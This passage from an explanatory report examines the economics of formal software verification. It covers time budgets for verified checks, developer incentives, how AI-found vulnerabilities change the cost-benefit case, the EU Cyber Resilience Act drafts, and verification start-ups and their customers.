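| Ten searches at a time | 10 minutes | $80 |
| An earlier proof covers 90% of the actions | 10 minutes | $8 |
| One 30-second search for each plan of 20 actions | 5 minutes | $4 |
| The same, if proving a plan takes five times as much work | 25 minutes | $20 |

Checking each action as well would add one second to any of these times.

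### Which uses can wait

The time available differs enormously between kinds of work. The limits in this table are rough assumptions:

| Use | Time available for each action | Verified gate | New proof search each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast automated trading | 100 microseconds | Yes, if it takes only microseconds | No |
| Robot control, 100 commands a second | 10 milliseconds | Yes | No |
| Software deployment | An hour | Yes | Often |
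| Laboratory orders | A day | Yes | Usually |

In fast trading, a gate can check that an order stays within a limit on price or size. If the time available is 100 microseconds, a gate like the one in *NOMOS* would use 3 per cent of it, at 3 microseconds, whereas a check of 5 milliseconds would take 50 times as long as allowed. Even a small delay may lose a trade to a faster rival, so traders have a stronger reason than most to do as much proving as possible beforehand. A fund that changes its holdings once a month could wait for a long proof search.

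Robots and aircraft add another difficulty, because they cannot always wait safely when an action is refused, as an agent making a refund can. An aircraft, for example, cannot stop in mid-air. Engineers therefore use run-time assurance, in which a monitor watches a complicated controller and switches to a simpler, trusted one before the machine reaches an unsafe state. They can prove the monitor and the backup controller correct in advance, so the machine needs no proof search while it is moving. The monitor still has to be quick, because a 5-millisecond check would use half of the robot's 10 milliseconds, and a slower robot may do less work than a competitor's. It must also switch early enough for the backup to recover, but switching too early reduces performance for no benefit.

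Software deployment suits proof-carrying code better because a new program, like a packet filter, may run millions of times after a single check. Developers often wait for tests to finish before a release, so a proof search of a few minutes adds little delay. An urgent security fix, however, might not be able to wait for a difficult proof.

A laboratory that orders synthetic DNA usually waits days for delivery, so even an hour-long proof search would add little to the wait. A supplier could check each order against a list of known dangerous sequences almost instantly, then use the remaining time to try to prove more about unfamiliar ones. But the supplier would first need a formal rule for deciding which unfamiliar sequences are dangerous.

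## Who pays for proof, and what would make them pay

A bank or laboratory that can wait for a proof still needs a reason to want one. Developers will pay for proofs that save them money or win them customers, but so far most of the benefit of more reliable software has gone to other people.

### Why developers have underpaid for correctness

Kleppmann calls bugs a negative externality, meaning a cost that falls on people other than those who caused it. Suppose a flaw in a hotel's booking software exposes the card details of 90,000 guests, and each guest spends an hour, worth $20, dealing with the consequences. The guests lose $1.8 million. If the developer spends $200,000 on repairs and compensation to the hotel, it bears a tenth of the combined $2 million loss. The hotel chose the software, so the guests couldn't have prevented this by choosing a better product.

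A hotel that wanted safer software would have trouble recognising it, since nearly every developer claims to take security seriously. In the worked example where 100 customers share the cost of specification and proof, each pays $3,100 extra. A customer who knew that the verified program would save them $5,000 in expected losses would pay that. But if only 40 per cent of the programs sold with this claim live up to it, and customers can't tell which, the claim is worth only $2,000 to them. That is less than the extra $3,100, so the verified program doesn't sell. Honest developers then stop verifying, so even fewer of the claims are true and customers will pay even less.

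A proof could help here, because a customer can run the checker without trusting the developer. But the customer would also have to understand the specification.

Developers also gain by releasing early. If a product earns $50,000 a month and verification delays it by two months, the delay costs $100,000, as much as verification cost in the first invented example. Developers can often fix bugs after the sale, but customers who are used to a rival's product may never switch.

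### How AI attacks move the break-even point

AI could change these incentives by making attacks more common. Claude Mythos Preview's discoveries in Firefox and OpenBSD have shown how cheaply a model can find flaws. In the abstracts for the seL4 Summit 2026, Alistair Woodman of the Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, which supports a family of programming languages, writes that AI analysis of code produced mostly "annoying AI-slop" in early 2025 but was finding critical vulnerabilities by early 2026. Metz, a New York Times reporter, writes that leading AI systems can now find and exploit flaws very quickly. Neither account gives the number of successful attacks, which a developer would need to put a value on a proof.

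The amount that a proof saves the developer is:

```
saving = chance of attack × loss × developer's share × share of attacks the proof stops
```

Suppose that a successful attack on the booking software causes a $2 million loss, that a proof would stop every attack, and that the developer tests the code either way. The table gives the chance of a successful attack, over the life of the product, at which verification starts to pay:

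| Cost of verification | Developer bears 10% of the loss | Developer bears 50% | Developer bears all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| $40,000 | 20% | 4% | 2% |

If the developer bears a tenth of the loss and the chance of attack is 10 per cent, a proof saves it $20,000 on average. If AI raises the chance to 30 per cent, the saving rises to $60,000, which justifies verification at $40,000 but not at $100,000. Together, more frequent attacks and cheaper proofs can therefore make verification worthwhile even when neither would alone.

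But the developer may have a cheaper option. If a $10,000 search with an AI model cut the chance of attack from 30 to 15 per cent, a proof would save only another $30,000, so verification at $40,000 would no longer pay for itself. A real proof would also stop only some attacks, because others use stolen passwords or flaws outside the specification. If it stopped half, every percentage in the table would double.

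Who bears the loss from an attack can matter as much as how likely the attack is. A law that raised the developer's share of that loss from 10 to 30 per cent would increase the saving as much as tripling the chance of attack.

### The European standard

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act may raise that share. It sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU and will apply in full from December 2027. Manufacturers that don't comply risk penalties and may lose access to the market. The EU has asked standards bodies to write 41 "harmonised" standards. If a product follows the relevant one, the authorities presume that it meets the law's requirements.

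At the seL4 Summit, June Andronick reported that her three proposals on formal verification, covering proofs of functional correctness, integrity and confidentiality, had all been accepted into the draft standard for operating systems. Before that, the draft did not mention formal verification. A manufacturer with a verified kernel would have received no credit for the proof and would still have had to collect weaker evidence, for example by running a tool that looks for memory errors. Andronick runs Proofcraft, which sells verification services for seL4, so she has a commercial interest in the standard.

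ETSI's *Essential cybersecurity requirements for operating systems* (2026), an interim draft from April by one of the EU's official standards bodies, includes all three measures but makes none of them compulsory. It sorts operating systems into 16 profiles by use, such as home routers, phones and company servers. In 14 profiles, the manufacturer must either prove functional correctness or run a static analysis tool, which searches the source code for memory errors. The other two, for low-risk products, have no required measures. The proofs of integrity and confidentiality are not on any profile's list of required measures.

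A manufacturer without a proof will almost certainly choose the static analysis tool, because it then only has to justify its choice of tool and explain any unresolved warnings. To use a proof instead, it needs a complete formal specification, a proof covering every security-relevant part of the product, and a detailed list of assumptions. An operating system built on seL4 also contains drivers and other services, so a proof about the kernel alone may not be enough.

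The draft therefore saves some work for manufacturers who already have proofs, but it does not make their competitors pay for any. The saving is only partial because eleven of the profiles also require a manufacturer to test unusual inputs, run tests that cover at least 95 per cent of the program's statements, or use a memory-safe language. A manufacturer cannot substitute a proof for these.

The wording may have changed since April, because ETSI expected substantial revisions. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support Cyber Resilience Act*, ETSI released drafts for 17 kinds of product on 13 August. The public enquiry on the August version, ETSI's *Cybersecurity requirements for operating systems* (2026), ran until 25 October. An independent guide, cyberresilienceact.eu's *What the 17 draft CRA product standards require* (2026), reported on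 11 November that the drafts were awaiting a formal vote. None was yet a harmonised standard, so following one did not bring the presumption of compliance. According to the guide, most products covered by the law fall outside all 17 categories.

The law's ban on releasing products with known exploitable vulnerabilities may do more to encourage proof. The ETSI draft lets manufacturers document the remaining risk or finish a repair already in progress, but each discovery still creates work for them. As AI models find more flaws, keeping unverified products compliant will become more expensive. Verified components should need less of this work, though cheap AI repairs would reduce their advantage.

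### The deadlock between regulators, market and technology

Regulators could create a market for proof by requiring it, but a panel description from the seL4 Summit explains why they haven't. Companies won't invest in better verification tools until there is a market for them, the market won't grow until regulators require verification, and regulators won't require it until the technology is mature. Regulators are cautious partly because they would be held responsible if a new requirement went wrong. They also have good reason to worry about a shortage of tools, training and qualified people.

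If AI can do most of the proof writing, the shortage of qualified people will matter less. The panel's moderator, Martin Dehnel-Wild, is chief scientist at Kry10, which develops an operating system based on seL4. He argues that AI is rapidly making formal methods easier to adopt. He blames most of the remaining obstacles on the field itself, saying it has promised too much, built awkward tools that barely work together, and neglected customers whose systems keep changing.

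Dehnel-Wild also thinks a product can be worth buying without being perfectly secure, as long as attacking it costs more than attacking something else. Suppose a thief expects to make $50,000 from a break-in, but the attack isn't worthwhile because finding a way in would take $60,000 of expert time. If AI cuts that cost to $6,000, the attack becomes worthwhile. A proof that rules out the easiest flaws might push the cost back above $50,000. That would make the customer safer, but some attacks would move to other companies. A proof can therefore be worth more to its buyer than to society, which is the reverse of the usual problem.

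### What the start-ups have shown

Private investors are already funding start-ups in this field without waiting for regulators. In March 2026, the start-up Axiom raised $200 million at a valuation of $1.6 billion, according to The Indian Express' *AI writes buggy code. A Silicon Valley startup wants to fix it* (2026). Axiom was a year old and had about 20 employees. Its rival Harmonic had reached a valuation of $1.45 billion the previous autumn.

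Both companies began with mathematics. Axiom's system got a perfect score on the Putnam exam, a difficult American mathematics competition for undergraduates. Axiom also reported high scores on a standard software verification benchmark, which suggests that some of the skill carries over to software. But a benchmark supplies the specification, and Bogdan Vasilescu, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told The Indian Express that it isn't always possible to specify what correct code means.

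Harmonic is somewhat closer to selling to industry. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that Harmonic's agent, Aristotle, now handles C and Verilog, a language for designing chips. Chipmakers including Nvidia are trying it. They have an unusually strong reason to pay for correctness, because they usually cannot fix a faulty circuit with a software update and may have to replace the chips. They may still decide not to buy Aristotle after trying it.

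A third company, &Truth, announced $70 million in funding on 29 October. According to TrustList's *&Truth raises $70m seed to prove code safe with AI-built proofs*, its founders include Clark Barrett, a Stanford computer scientist, and Ilya Sergey, who led the Lean work on the Move borrow checker. The company wants to check code in many programming languages and produce proofs that outsiders can inspect. Kim (2026) reports in *&Truth Raises $70 Million to Automate Formal Software Verification* that the company plans to release its basic libraries as open-source software but did not name its investors or give a valuation.

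The strongest evidence about software connected with &Truth comes from its staff's earlier research. Sergey's proof concerned the rules of the borrow checker and not the compiler code that applies them. Inc. Russia also describes an AI tool, built by a researcher who joined &Truth in August and her colleagues, that completed a verification project on the Signal protocol in half a day for less than $500. A similar task had previously taken three specialists five months:

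```
3 people × 5 months                 = 15 person-months, or 1.25 person-years
1.25 person-years × $200,000        = $250,000
$250,000 ÷ $500                     = 500 times cheaper
```

If the two tasks were equivalent, the saving would be far bigger than in most of the projects described earlier. But the magazine calls them only "similar", and the $500 probably excludes the cost of building the tool and preparing the task.

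Metz reports that &Truth and its competitors hope to do software verification in hours or days that would take experts years, though he says AI is much harder to train for this than for mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI are working on the same problem, so a start-up could be right about demand and still lose its customers to a larger company.

Smaller start-ups have chosen markets where mistakes are expensive and the rules are fairly clear. *SiliconANGLE's Pramaana Labs raises $27M to make AI prove its answers (2026)* describes a system for tax, medicine, cybersecurity and financial compliance that returns an AI's answer only if the system can prove that the answer follows the rules. Logical Intelligence has found early customers in cryptocurrency, according to *Logical Intelligence*, a page by Pebblebed, one of its investors. That fits the economic account, since a bug in a smart contract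 can let a thief take customers' money immediately. Theorem Labs has raised $6 million to verify AI-written code, according to VentureBeat's *Theorem wants to stop AI-written bugs before they ship*.

These investments show that some people expect a market, but they are not evidence that verified software can compete. Investors who think a company has a 10 per cent chance of becoming worth $16 billion and a 90 per cent chance of becoming worthless could value it at $1.6 billion, the same as Axiom's valuation, even though they expect it to fail. Early sales could also be misleading, because a company with $200 million from investors can afford to sell proofs at a loss.

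### Who has bought proof so far

Most clear examples of adoption involve proofs that people wrote, or at least proofs that don't depend on AI. Amazon's verified authorization program protects the company's own cloud business, so Amazon would bear much of the loss if the program failed. Inc. Russia reports that Apple has used formal verification for a cryptographic library but updates the library cautiously because each audit takes a long time. AI-written proof repairs could make such updates easier.

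Governments are also important customers. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has worked with seL4 for ten years and built products and systems on it, according to the seL4 Summit abstracts. American military programmes are paying for seL4-based software for satellites and ground vehicles. Defence agencies suffer the consequences of a successful attack themselves, and they can insist on proof even when an unverified product is cheaper.

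Companies' interest in proofs often depends on savings beyond those from having fewer bugs. ABB, which makes control equipment for power grids and transport, has evaluated the seL4 kernel as a way to run safety-critical and ordinary software on the same machine. Because seL4 keeps the two apart, ABB could update the ordinary software, as the Cyber Resilience Act requires, without having to recertify as much of the safety-critical part. A company might therefore pay for a proof to save on certification even if it expected few attacks.

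Tight budgets also affect what customers choose to verify. The engineering company DornerWorks needed a verified network driver for a system already in use. The verification company Galois considered newer approaches designed to make drivers easier to prove correct, but it verified the existing C driver because of the deadline and budget. Cheaper AI-written proofs could let more customers pay for jobs like this, particularly companies that can't afford to replace old software.

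Some buyers have been disappointed. Will Wilson, who heads the software-testing company Antithesis, told Inc. Russia that his company had spent millions of dollars on formal verification and that its own tests then found more faults in the verified code. He sells an alternative to proof, but he has also paid for it. Andronick and Gerwin Klein, her colleague at Proofcraft, warn in the same article that AI-written specifications could give developers a false sense of security. If that happens often, buyers may trust proofs as little as they trust other security claims.

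There is little public evidence so far of finished products sold with AI-written proofs. The Indian Express, Metz and Inc. Russia report no prices paid by customers, insurance discounts for verified software, or contracts in which a supplier accepts liability for the properties it has proved. Private contracts may include such terms, but unless they are made public, it is hard to judge what a proof is worth to a buyer.

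Insurance could give developers a direct reason to verify. If an insurer covers the full $2 million loss from an attack on the booking software, and the chance of an attack is 10 per cent, it expects to pay out $200,000. A proof that stopped half of the attacks would halve that amount, so the insurer could offer a discount of up to $100,000. But to set the discount, it would need to know which attacks the specification covers and how often those attacks succeed against similar software without a proof.
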